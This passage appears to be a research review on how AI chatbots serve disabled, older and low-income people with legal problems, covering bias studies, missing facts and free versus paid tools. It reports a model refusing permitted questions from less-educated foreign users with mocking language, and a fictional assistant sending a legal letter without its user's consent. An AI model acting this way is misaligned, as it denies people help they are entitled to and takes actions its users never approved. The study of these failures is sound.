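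Participants differed over whether it was safer to confide in a chatbot or a person. Six found it easier to confide in the chatbot because it would not judge them. One said that ride-hailing drivers had cancelled after learning that the passenger was blind. Three others told the chatbot less than they would tell a person they trusted, because they were concerned about the company that stores the conversation. One of these three acknowledged having alternatives that many blind people lack, such as a sighted spouse and a paid service that describes images. People on low incomes who are this careful may have to go without help.

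A 2026 AFB survey, which Taheri and colleagues cite, found the same division. For sensitive documents, 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would if a technology company received the images. Benefits letters and eviction notices are sensitive documents of this kind.

Most of the people in Johnson and colleagues' focus groups were comfortable mentioning their disability to a chatbot, because they thought they would get poor answers otherwise, but some held back their address, income and Social Security number. A chatbot doesn't need a Social Security number, but it cannot give a reliable answer about eviction without knowing the state and city, or about legal aid without a rough idea of income. Users can give their city and an income range instead of a street address and exact salary, but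 they may not know that this is enough.

### What assistants do with a disclosure

The largest experiment on disclosure concerns autism. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, collected 345,000 responses from six models to everyday dilemmas of the form "Should I do A or B?" Each dilemma related to one of 12 stereotypes about autistic people. The researchers compared the advice when the user mentioned being autistic with the advice when the user did not, and measured the gap as

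(higher rate − lower rate) ÷ higher rate,

where each rate is how often the model recommended a given option.

The largest gap came from dilemmas about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining in 74.4% of cases when the user was autistic and 15.5% otherwise, a gap of 0.79 as a share of the higher rate. Across the six models, mentioning autism made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Autism made little difference in dilemmas about intelligence or honesty.

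The dilemmas most relevant to legal problems were about whether to confront someone, such as a stranger who bumps into the user and does not apologise. Mentioning autism generally made the models less likely to recommend confrontation. The gaps were modest, ranging from 0.15 to 0.20 in the three models where they were largest. A gap of 0.20 means, for example, that a model would recommend confrontation 40% of the time instead of 50%. Many legal problems begin with a similar choice, whether to challenge a landlord or employer or let the matter go. If the pattern holds there, an autistic tenant who mentions autism to learn about extra rights might also be gently discouraged from using them.

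Nobody has tested this, and there are reasons for doubt. All six models are now old, and some, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were their makers' smaller ones. The dilemmas were matters of taste, unlike a question about a deadline, which has a right answer. Cautious advice is also not always worse. When Wohn and colleagues showed examples to 11 autistic adults, some found the advice supportive and others found it infantilising.

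Seven of the 12 participants in a study by Taheri and colleagues welcomed an assistant storing their disclosures and using them in later conversations, because they no longer had to repeat themselves. But the information also turned up where it did not belong. One participant, who had mentioned caregivers once, got a reminder about them at the end of every answer. Another looked things up for clients, and the assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own. The same could happen to a daughter who uses her own account to ask about her mother's eviction. Users may not know what an assistant has stored. In a study of 80 ChatGPT users that Taheri and colleagues cite, 35% had health information in the chatbot's memory, and the system had created 96% of all the entries without a request from the user.

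Assistants also ignored what people had told them. One warned a participant with spinal muscular atrophy, who cannot stand, not to stand up too quickly. The same participant, who receives disability benefits, was annoyed by repeated warnings about protecting those benefits. But that warning might be the most valuable part of the answer for someone who did not know that extra income or savings can reduce some American benefits.

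Taheri and colleagues propose that assistants check each answer against what the user has said they cannot do, keep stored facts within the context they came from, and tell the user when a stored fact has shaped an answer. They advise against assistants asking about disability, because no participant suggested it and one was uncomfortable with the idea.

When answering legal questions, a chatbot could avoid asking whether the user is disabled by adding a sentence such as "If you have a disability, you can also ask the court for documents in a format you can use." Marian would then learn of the right without revealing anything. But this would make the answer longer, and CDT's reviewers marked answers down when extra material buried the point. One GPT-4 answer was 224 words long and did not reach the voter's question until the ninth sentence. The added sentence would have to be short and come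 straight after the deadline.

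## Same question, different person: experiments on education, language and missing facts

Other things about a person besides disability can change a chatbot's answer. Two tenants with identical eviction notices may get unequal help from the same model because it responds to who they seem to be, based on what they reveal about themselves or how they write. It may also happen because one tenant describes the problem less well, and even an impartial model will then serve that person worse. Only the developer can correct a biased model, but a chatbot can often get missing facts by asking a question.

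### Invented users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, looked for bias by putting a short biography of a supposed user before each test question. The biography showed how much schooling the user had and whether English was their first language. A language model wrote most of the biographies, but to compare educated users from the United States, Iran and China, the researchers adapted the online biographies of real PhD students. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions: the 817 in TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They also asked every question without a biography, as a baseline.

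On TruthfulQA, all three models answered significantly fewer questions correctly for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the baseline. The effects were weaker on SciQ. Claude clearly did worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small declines could be due to chance. Llama 3's only significant decline among less educated users was for those who were also non-native speakers, and the evidence for it was marginal. Overall, accuracy dropped most for less educated non-native speakers. Among well-educated users, country made almost no difference to GPT-4's and Llama 3's accuracy, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

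Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% in the baseline. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused these users no more often than usual. The test counts refusals against accuracy, so they could account for up to about seven percentage points of Claude's loss with these users. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of them, including imitations of broken English. In one, Claude said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude gave other users correct answers to questions that it refused to answer for these users.

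Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that preference training, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its replies, is partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model might learn to offer a popular misconception to users who seem less educated. Training that discourages misinformation might also teach it to refuse when a user seems unlikely to understand the answer. They also think stereotypes in the training text may contribute. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because that would require testing the same model before and after preference training.

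Few people begin a legal question with a paragraph about their schooling, and the researchers accept that the generated biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. They defend the method by noting that some assistants remember facts about users between conversations. Some TruthfulQA questions touch on the law, but they test popular misconceptions, not advice on a user's own legal problem.

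### What later studies found

All three models are long out of date. The experiments date from 2024, although MIT News' *Study* described the models as "leading AI models" when the paper appeared at an AI conference in 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with the models people use now.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025), a later study of whether personal facts in a chatbot's memory affect its emotional reasoning, found much less of an effect from schooling, income or disability. In a supplementary test, the researchers told three models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, that the user had a degree or had dropped out of high school, earned over $200,000 or under $15,000, or did or did not have a disability. They reported no systematic bias on any of these, though they did find it for gender, age, religion and ethnicity. The test used only ten basic profiles, so it could easily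 have missed a small effect, and reading emotions is very different from legal tasks such as working out a filing deadline.

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* included legal questions and questions about American benefits. The researchers took real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people whose age, gender and ethnicity they knew, and placed each conversation before a yes-or-no question whose answer should not depend on who asks it. Llama 3 and Qwen3, both open models, were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. The average gap was at most about 0.05 in log odds, which would lower a 50% chance of hearing "yes" by little more than one percentage point. On legal questions, the groups that one model favoured tended to be those the other disfavoured, so the results show no common bias against any group. The researchers had also picked the legal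 questions on which each model was least certain, so its answers to other legal questions probably vary less. They did not check whether the answers were correct.

Recent evidence of a penalty is stronger for people who write less fluent English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests into English at several levels of fluency, then had 34 open models answer a sample of 5,000. The researchers rated each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as content, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), and another model scored the replies out of five. Each extra point on one quality was associated with a reply score 0.04 to 0.14 higher. The difference between the lowest and highest ratings on one quality would therefore be 0.12 to 0.42, compared with about 0.21 for a tenfold increase in model size.

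These were all writing tasks, so the results probably apply best to someone who wants a letter to a landlord, as many people in the JUSTICE survey did. The automatic scores agreed only moderately with human raters' scores (correlation 0.55). Content (how fully a request develops its ideas) and mechanics mattered most, so part of the penalty may come from what people leave out rather than from how foreign they sound.

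Income has had less attention. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, by having them complete posts and video captions from poorer and better-off online communities. The models adapted their style only slightly, and their style came closer to that of better-off people when they had more text. The study did not measure the quality of advice.

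### What people leave out

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, measured how well people without legal training describe a case. They recruited 16 Chinese undergraduates, eight of them law students, and chose 50 real civil judgments, each decided on two disputed points. Two legal experts had identified the most important fact for each point. The students read the plaintiff's claims and the facts for two minutes. The researchers then removed the text, and the students wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff.

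The law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%, although the two groups wrote accounts of similar length. The difference is larger for complete accounts. Law students included both key facts in 317 of 400 accounts (79%), and the others did so in 224 of 400 (56%). The others left out both facts in 79 accounts, and the law students in 24.

Legal training probably helps people notice which facts matter, as the researchers argue. But with only eight people in each group, a few unusually careful or careless students could have moved the averages considerably. The task was also harder than real life in some ways and easier in others. A tenant has lived through the dispute and can look at the notice again, but has to pick the facts out of months of phone calls and arguments. The students started from a tidy summary of facts that a court had already established.

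Real requests can be far shorter than the students' accounts. In *LLMs & Legal Aid*, Kuk and Harasta (2025) analysed queries to a legal chatbot that Frank Bold, a Czech group offering commercial and free legal services, opened to the public between May and July 2023. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and drew on the group's own guides. After removing duplicates and irrelevant questions, they had 3,847 queries from 1,252 users. Half of the queries were no longer than 117 characters, roughly one sentence. Some were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce".

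About 70% of the queries contained no facts about the user's situation. That is less alarming than it sounds, because 65% asked for information about the law, and someone who wants to know what an easement is need not describe their garden. Missing facts matter more in the 1,349 queries that asked what to do. Kuk and Harasta do not report how many of these lacked facts, but their other counts set a minimum. Only 129 queries gave facts, asked for advice and left the form of the answer open. Another 1,099 placed some limit on the answer, and 117 of those neither gave facts nor asked for advice. So at least

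1,349 − 129 − (1,099 − 117) = 238

queries asked for advice without giving any facts. The true number could be much higher. It all depends on GPT-4o's sorting of the queries, which nobody checked.

A minority of users had the opposite problem and told the chatbot far too much. Kuk, who removed the personal details before sharing the data, found their volume "staggering". The researchers suspect that people feared leaving out something essential. The tool accepted one question at a time and allowed no follow-up, so users could not learn from it which details it needed. Fifty-five percent of users asked only one question.

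Frank Bold collected no information about users' age, income or disability. People had to register with a name and email address, and 281 of the 1,543 who registered never asked a question.

### One notice, two dates

The example of Marian, the invented tenant with low vision, shows how much a missing fact can matter. Suppose her city gives tenants five days to answer an eviction notice, including weekends, starting the day after the date printed on the notice. On Monday 9 March she types: "I found a notice on my door this morning telling me to pay or leave. How long do I have to answer?"

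Her deadline depends on the date on the notice. If it is dated that day, she has until Saturday 14 March, but the court is closed at weekends, so she should file by Friday. If the landlord dated it Tuesday 3 March and put it up late, the five days ended on Sunday. She then needs to ring the court or legal aid that morning and ask whether the court will accept a late answer.

Marian's question looks complete because she has told the truth and mentioned a day. A chatbot that counts from that morning without saying so would give her five days she may not have. It could avoid the error by asking for the printed date, or it could answer without asking: "If the notice is dated 4 March or later, you still have time. If it is dated earlier, the deadline has passed and you should ring the court today." The second approach would be safer for someone who has to wait for a neighbour to read the notice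 to her, provided the chatbot knows which city she lives in.

### How models handle the gap

Zhang, Li and colleagues gave the students' incomplete accounts to three models and sorted the replies into four types.

| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the user that the account was incomplete | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gave advice for the different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
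| Gave general advice without mentioning the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the outcome anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The first two rows both count as reasonable replies, because advice for different possibilities can be as useful as a question, as in Marian's case. Even so, about 60% of GPT-5.4's and GLM-5's replies ignored the missing facts, as did 68% of Kimi K2.5's. In one case, a farmer wanted compensation from a neighbour who had taken 500 bundles of cornstalks. The farmer mentioned an earlier settlement between them but not its terms, which may have given the neighbour the cornstalks. Kimi K2.5 replied that the farmer could "absolutely sue" and explained how to file the claim.

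Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, call this tendency presumptuousness and consider it especially serious in law, where much of the work is deciding whether there is enough evidence to reach a conclusion. It also occurs outside Chinese cases. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models on American legal questions, 144 of which lacked a fact that practising lawyers considered decisive. The median model identified only 44% of the missing elements. Some models hedged every answer, even when the question was complete, and others made unstated assumptions about the missing facts.

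### Whether follow-up questions help

When a client's account leaves out important facts, a lawyer asks questions, and developers can instruct a chatbot to do the same. The main part of *LexPilot* turned each of 432 Chinese judgments into two versions of a client's conversation with a lawyer, one complete and one without the decisive facts. The researchers told ten models to predict the court's verdict or, if something essential was missing, to ask for one fact at a time and explain why it mattered. Another model, which had the facts of the case, played the client.

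The predictions are scored by weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement with the court and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The court could support, partly support or dismiss each claim, and the penalty for confusing support with dismissal is four times as large as for being one step out. The three strongest models scored as follows.

| Model | Incomplete account | After follow-up questions | Complete account | Share of the gap closed |
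|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 | 30% |

Follow-up questions improved the predictions of eight of the ten models, but none predicted as well as it did when given the complete account. The main difficulty was choosing what to ask. When the researchers required a question, Claude Opus 5 asked at least one relevant and answerable question within two attempts in 74% of cases, and the other models did worse. In a further test, the researchers constructed conversations in which the questions missed the decisive facts, and the three strongest models all predicted worse than if they had asked nothing.

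A model that asks for missing facts may also ask unnecessary questions. Claude Opus 5 recognised 84% of the incomplete accounts, but it also asked for more information in 39% of the complete ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues accept this because a premature answer does more harm than an unnecessary question. That is right for most users, but each extra question is a bigger burden for someone who types with a single switch or listens to every reply through a screen reader, and some may give up before they get an answer.

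The simulated clients were also unusually helpful. They answered relevant questions promptly and accurately from a file, whereas a real tenant may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question. When the researchers made the simulated client vague at first, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.518 to 0.478. It fell to 0.450 when the client gave a wrong or incomplete answer and corrected it in the next turn. Both scores are still above the 0.431 it achieved without asking questions, which suggests that asking still helps when people are somewhat muddled.

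People who say little may benefit least from AI legal help. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients in 461 Chinese and American cases and then write a legal memo. Each client appeared in four versions: cooperative, dependent (deferential and unsure what matters), withdrawn and adversarial. The models did worst with dependent and withdrawn clients, and almost as well with adversarial clients as with cooperative ones. Even GPT-5.5, the best model, asked only 58% of the questions that legal experts thought necessary. With one evasive client, Kimi K2.6 treated the unanswered questions as settled in the client's favour.

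Some people M.E.L Research interviewed found it hard to admit to a solicitor that they were struggling, and they might resemble the withdrawn clients. But no study has shown that older, disabled or poorer people behave this way more often than others, and some may speak more freely to a chatbot than to a solicitor.

Developers have tried other ways to draw out the facts. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) describes a system that asks the user clarifying questions before it answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *I Don't Know What to Say*, generate a short questionnaire for each vague query. A court or legal aid office could do something simpler, since its chatbot usually covers one subject and one place. For evictions, its lawyers could write the three or four questions that decide most cases, and the chatbot could ask them of every user. A fixed list does not depend on the model detecting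 that a fact is missing. It could also reduce the oversharing that Kuk and Harasta found, because users would know which details to give. There is no standard yet for how legal tools should collect facts from users.

### A test with the people concerned

There is fairly strong evidence, at least from simulated clients, that missing facts make legal answers worse, but only weak and mixed evidence that current chatbots give people worse legal answers because of who they seem to be. Neither kind of study shows how much older, disabled or poorer people are disadvantaged. Poole-Dayan and colleagues invented their users, and the people in the *LexPilot* pilot were university students, presumably young and certainly better educated than average. The gap between law students and others may be wider or narrower among people in their seventies, who may have dealt with more landlords and benefit offices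 than most undergraduates.

A better test would recruit older, disabled and low-income people and a comparison group, partly through legal aid offices and by phone to reach people who are rarely online. Each person would receive the same mock notice, in large print, braille or audio if needed, and ask a chatbot about it in their own words, by typing or speaking. They should keep the notice throughout. Taking it away, as in the *LexPilot* pilot, would test memory as well as legal understanding, which would be unfair to people with memory problems and unlike real life.

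Lawyers would list the decisive facts and the correct answers in advance. The researchers would then give each account to the models in three forms: as the person wrote it, rewritten in neutral prose with the same facts, and rewritten with the missing facts added. If the shares of correct answers for a group are *a*, *n* and *c* respectively, its total loss splits into two parts:

c − a = (n − a) + (c − n)

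The first bracket is the loss caused by how people write or what they reveal about themselves, and the second is the loss caused by missing facts. Comparing the brackets between groups would show whether a developer should work on reducing the model's bias or on improving the questions it asks. A fourth condition would show how much of the second loss the chatbot can recover by asking real participants follow-up questions.

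Such a study would have to be much larger than the *LexPilot* pilot. If each person asked one question, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups with 70% and 60% correct answers, at the usual 5% significance level. Having each person ask about several notices would reduce that number, but it would tire the participants who find chatbots hardest to use.

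## Free and paid legal AI: what people on low incomes get

People who can pay for legal AI may get a stronger model, or a lawyer who checks what the model writes, while people who cannot pay get whatever the free version produces. Legal scholars were worried about this gap before ChatGPT came out. The usual reply is that a free tool with faults is still better than no help, which is what many poor people with legal problems get now.

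### The two-tier argument

*Access to A.I. Justice* (Simshaw, 2022) describes three unequal legal systems that people fear AI could lead to. In the first, some people have good but expensive human lawyers, and the rest get cheap, inferior AI. In the second, AI surpasses human lawyers, but only large firms and their wealthy clients can afford it. In the third, AI changes little, and some people can pay for legal help while others can't.

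Anyone can open a capable chatbot for free in 2026, so the fear that only large firms would have good AI looks dated. The concern now is that people who can pay will get AI backed by a lawyer and everyone else will get AI alone. In *AI in Legal Services*, Keating and Gosling (2026) interviewed five experts for the Legal Services Board, several of whom made this prediction. These experts expected free or cheap tools to offer basic guidance, and more reliable services to add professional oversight and insurance.

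A tenant can end up worse off even as her own AI tool improves, because her landlord has AI too. Slaw's *A Digital Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) argues that lawyers in Canada already had far better digital resources than people without lawyers, and that AI adds to their lead. *AI Legal Tools Could Be Too Pricey For Those Most In Need* (Poggio, 2024) reports an example from the New York State Bar Association, that landlords could use AI to bring more cases against tenants who lack the same tools to respond.

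Simshaw proposes fitting AI to the person, the legal issue and the procedure, which requires lawyers and technologists to work together. Simshaw argues that current rules on legal services hinder this, and recommends regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can test tools that the rules would otherwise forbid. *Interoperable Legal AI for Access to Justice* (Simshaw, 2025) adds that self-help tools, legal services and courts need consistent technology and procedures, and that courts should take the lead.

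### When imperfect help beats none

The case for free AI starts from the shortage of lawyers. Glover (2025) reports in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* that legal aid in Boston turns away over 60% of requests, leaving people to try to solve their problems alone. *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025) argues that free lawyers will never close the gap in legal help in the United States. Lawyers who take a share of the winnings want disputes worth about $50,000 or more, and most disputes are smaller. The article recommends looser regulation of the profession, simpler procedures and responsible use of AI.

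The strength of this argument depends on what happens to someone who does nothing. If Marian, the invented tenant, never answers her eviction notice, she will probably lose by default. A mediocre AI answer is unlikely to leave her worse off, unless she would otherwise have phoned legal aid.

Somebody deciding whether to sue has more to lose. Suppose that a worker is owed £1,000 in sick pay and would have to pay £500 if his claim failed. With a chance *p* of winning, claiming is better than doing nothing if

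1,000*p* > 500(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above one third. If his real chance is one in five, and a chatbot persuades him that he will probably win, he loses £200 on average by claiming. So imperfect help is safer for people defending themselves than for people starting a case, and, as the court data below show, the measured growth has been among people starting cases.

### What money buys

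In May 2024, when Poggio wrote, the free version of ChatGPT used an older model, while subscribers got GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude had a $20-a-month plan, and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers, cost $250 a month for one user. Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, said even $20 a month could be a major expense for a legal aid organisation short of money. Vivian Wesson, who chaired the New York bar's task force on AI, thought the price of the tool was a secondary problem, since many people struggle to pay for broadband or food.

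AI of a given quality has since become far cheaper. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $20 service would cost about $1.54 after one year and 12 cents after two. A free tool could therefore soon match what subscribers get today.

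This weakens the two-tier argument but doesn't refute it. Companies don't have to pass on their savings, and paying customers will have moved on to something better. That gap doesn't matter to a tenant who only needs the right deadline, as long as her chatbot is good enough, unless her landlord's lawyer has the better one. Epoch AI's estimate also covers only the price of AI, and lawyers' hourly rates have not fallen 13-fold.

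Some tools that draw on legal sources are now open to the public. LegalTech Monitor's *Claude for Legal and Access to Justice* (2026) describes the legal features Anthropic released for Claude in May 2026. They included more than 20 connectors (links that let the chatbot use an outside service) and 12 add-ons for particular areas of practice. Most of the release was for law firms and companies, but anyone can turn on four connectors that serve access to justice. These include Courtroom5, which helps people without lawyers, and CourtListener, a free archive of court records. Anthropic also offered discounts to qualifying legal aid organisations. The four connectors reduce the price barrier, but people need to know about them to use them.

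Keating and Gosling list several specialised tools in England and Wales. CaseCraft.AI takes people through the small claims process, Garfield AI writes low-cost letters to recover debts, and LawConnect gives instant advice on subjects such as immigration, family and employment law. Small claims and debt recovery mostly involve someone who is owed money, so cheap debt letters may help a plumber with an unpaid bill, but they can also bring more letters to people who can't pay.

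It is unclear whether paying gets people a better legal answer, because researchers do not seem to have published tests of free and paid tools on the same problems. A higher price does not guarantee a correct answer. Keating and Gosling cite a 2024 test by Surani and Ho in which AI tools made for law hallucinated in at least one query out of six. Those tools and the free chatbots of that year are now old. A useful new test would compare a free chatbot, a subscription and a service with a lawyer's check on the same eviction notice, because the two-tier argument assumes that poor people will go without the lawyer's check.

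### What people expect from a free tool

Keating and Gosling's research shows what the public thinks it gets from legal AI. They work for M.E.L Research, which also studied digital exclusion. After the expert interviews, they held workshops in London, Manchester and Cardiff in December 2025. They report that 60 people attended, though their appendix profiles only 48. They then ran an online discussion with 40 people in January 2026 and surveyed 1,000 people online in February and March. The Legal Services Board published the results in June 2026.

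The board describes the survey as representative of the population of England and Wales. The sample matches the population by age, gender, ethnicity and region, but it excluded anyone who had never used a legal service, and the survey had no questions about income or disability. It therefore shows the views of past users of legal services on free tools, but not those of people on low incomes.

Respondents expected paid tools to be slightly better than free ones. The table shows the share who expected each kind to meet a standard usually or always.

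| Expectation | Paid tools | Free tools |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 79% | 68% |
| Transparent | 79% | 70% |
| Unbiased | 78% | 68% |
| Protects customers from harm | 76% | 62% |
| Pays compensation for losses | 70% | 55% |

More than half of respondents expected that they would usually or always be compensated if a free tool's advice lost them money. Keating and Gosling report that AI tools are often not covered by the rules that give a solicitor's clients insurance and redress. Many users of free tools are therefore relying on protection they probably don't have.

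In the workshops, people accepted that free tools would have advertisements, slower responses and fewer functions. They objected to free tools that were much less accurate, more biased or less open about personal data, or that gave no access to a person. One participant wanted accuracy and transparency to be the same for everyone because they were "too important to have to put behind a paid barrier".

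### David's sick pay

Keating and Gosling explored these expectations with invented stories set in the 2030s. In one, David, a warehouse worker in his fifties, cannot afford a solicitor after his employer refuses him sick pay. He turns to WorkMateAI, a free employment rights assistant, which quickly and confidently summarises his rights and drafts his letters. Some of its advice is out of date, and some is based on American and Australian law. He loses at the tribunal and has to pay part of his employer's costs. When he tries to complain, the chatbot he reaches does not help, and the company is based abroad.

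In the workshop version, the developers had not updated the tool for 18 months because they had lost funding. David's claim cited cases that did not exist and missed a deadline. He had believed the council was behind the tool because he had seen it on a local community website.

David's defeat is harsher than most because employment tribunals in England and Wales seldom order a losing worker to pay the employer's costs. But the faults in the advice are plausible. In CDT's 2024 test, chatbots gave voters outdated law, and many people would not notice if advice relied on law from the wrong country.

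Respondents said what they would expect of WorkMateAI before they learned how the story ended. They had already been told that the quality of such tools "varies dramatically". Even so, 67% expected the tool always to be up to date with every change in the law, and another 20% expected it to keep up with important changes. Only 52% expected it to use the law of England and Wales alone. For complaints, 66% expected a process with a real person, and 23% expected one with a chatbot.

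People aged 65 and over were more pessimistic about AI in legal services than the sample as a whole. Among them, 49% thought it would make protection from harm worse, compared with 34% of all respondents, and 39% thought it would make services less transparent, compared with 29%. But they expected more of WorkMateAI. Most thought it would always be up to date with every change (73%) and would use only the law of England and Wales (60%), and 76% expected to be able to complain to a person.

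Keating and Gosling see a risk of over-confidence in the 73% of older people who expect a legal AI tool to be up to date. The figure is only six points above that for everyone, so older people differ little from respondents overall. The word "expect" is also ambiguous. Respondents who distrust AI may have meant that a legal tool ought to be up to date, which would fit their pessimism. If they were instead predicting that it would be, an older person who tries a free tool may see no reason to check the date of its information. Asking how likely the tool was to be up to date would have settled which they meant.

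### Five safeguards and their price

Five protections came up throughout the research as conditions for accepting legal AI: a minimum guarantee of accuracy, no important action without informed consent, some human oversight, redress for harm, and protection of personal data. Keating and Gosling doubt that tools can provide all five cheaply. They think the gap between what people want and what they get is widest on accuracy and accountability, and warn that extra protection could mean fewer or more expensive tools.

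Another of their stories shows how quickly human help uses up a budget. Leah, who is 28, pays £8 a month for an assistant with daily legal updates, human oversight, insurance and two hours a year with a real lawyer. James, a care worker, uses the free assistant on his phone and ends up with a far worse tenancy agreement than hers. Leah's subscription brings in £96 a year. One workshop participant remembered paying lawyers £200 to £400 an hour, and at £200 Leah's two hours would cost £400. The company could therefore afford for at most

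96 ÷ 400 = 24%

of its subscribers to use their full allowance, with nothing left over for the AI or the insurance. The service works only if most people rarely call the lawyer, as with any insurance. Providing the same for free would need a subsidy.

In the survey, 47% of respondents leaned towards the view that a strict minimum standard would protect users, while 28% thought it would limit innovation and stop affordable tools from helping people who can't otherwise pay for legal support. Among people from ethnic minorities, 33% leaned towards the first view and 45% towards the second, and those aged 18 to 34 were evenly split. These two groups were the most optimistic about AI and also the most worried about losing free tools. Given a choice between mandatory rules and a voluntary quality mark, 57% of respondents preferred rules and 24% the mark.

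The stories may have pushed respondents towards supporting regulation. David and James, the two characters who rely on free tools, both fare badly. A fairer set of stories would also include someone who got help from a free tool and would otherwise have had none.

### AI that acts without asking

People objected most strongly to AI that acts on its own. In the third story, an assistant monitors the tenancy, work and benefits of Jon, a delivery driver. When his landlord proposes an illegal rent increase, the assistant sends a formal letter to the landlord and the landlord's solicitor. Jon finds out when the landlord rings him, annoyed. The landlord then drops the increase.

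Even though the story ended well, participants were uncomfortable. Most survey respondents (57%) had expected the assistant to warn Jon and show him a draft, and only 18% had expected it to send a letter itself. In their own affairs, 68% did not want a legal tool to act without their explicit consent, even to protect their interests, and 63% did not want this even if they could easily undo the action. When asked which concerns were most urgent, 56% picked AI acting without their knowledge or consent, more than picked any other concern.

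Respondents were just as firm when asked to imagine someone more vulnerable, for example because of poverty or a health condition, and 81% agreed that AI should never act automatically for such a person when the stakes are high. The survey did not record income or disability, so it is unclear whether poor or disabled respondents felt the same.

Asking for permission can itself exclude people. An assistant could draft an answer to an eviction notice for Marian, a tenant who uses a screen reader, and wait for her approval, but the deadline will pass if her screen reader never announces the request. She could instead give permission in advance for the assistant to file the draft on the last day if she has not replied. One workshop participant in Cardiff would have rejected that because they wanted a yes-or-no question before each action, even for people who had agreed when they installed the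 app. Advance permission seems better for a tenant who would otherwise lose by default, provided someone has explained it to her.

### Whether cheap drafting helps in court

American federal courts record whether each party has a lawyer, so researchers can look for changes since ChatGPT came out. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases filed since 2005. Cases with a self-represented litigant made up about 11% of these until 2022, then 14.5% in the 2024 financial year and 16.8% in 2025. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed.

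*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports an almost identical rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, but the upper figure is not directly comparable with Shah and Levy's 16.8%. Shah and Levy's figure is for a single year and includes defendants, while Cohen-Sasson's covers only plaintiffs (people who bring cases) and averages the whole period since ChatGPT's release. Cohen-Sasson's figure for the last quarter of the 2025 financial year was 22.3%.

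Nearly all of the growth in Shah and Levy's data came from plaintiffs. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. A tenant facing eviction is a defendant, usually in a state or local court. Those courts handle over 90% of American civil cases, and the median state filing fee is about half the federal fee of $405. The federal figures are therefore weak evidence about people like Marian.

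### Finding AI text in complaints

Shah and Levy also checked complaints, the documents that open a case, for AI-written text. They ran 200 randomly chosen complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share it flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be between about 13% and 24%.

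The sample behind the 18% figure includes complaints written by lawyers, and probably too many of them, so the figure is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* mistakenly describes all 1,600 complaints as coming from people without lawyers. Its other objections deserve more attention. Pangram's published accuracy test did not use legal text, and detectors can wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers and miss reworded AI text.

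Only one of the 800 older complaints was wrongly flagged as AI-written, which largely answers the first objection because those complaints are legal text. This is weaker evidence that non-native speakers' writing is not wrongly flagged, because the sample contains few complaints by people without lawyers. If the detector missed some AI text, the true share is higher than 18%.

Cohen-Sasson used a different method on 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases or a broad category of other cases under federal statutes. A complaint scores higher if its sentences vary less in length, its vocabulary is more varied and it uses more words typical of AI writing. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson takes the share of complaints that score above a threshold and subtracts the share of older complaints that do. The difference is the estimated effect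 of AI, 13.9% of complaints that people wrote freely instead of on a court form. This figure leaves out people who used a chatbot only for research or advice.

Neither method can show that AI caused the rise in cases. Georgetown Law instead proposes economic hardship, because people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. That would produce more self-represented defendants, but their number fell. Hardship could still lead more people to sue without a lawyer. Georgetown Law also blames the federal government's retreat from enforcing civil rights and consumer law in 2025. This may explain part of that year's jump, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the financial year that ended in September 2024. AI probably accounts for much of the rise, since growth was largest in cases that depend mainly on writing a clear account, such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes,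 and nearly absent in patent cases.

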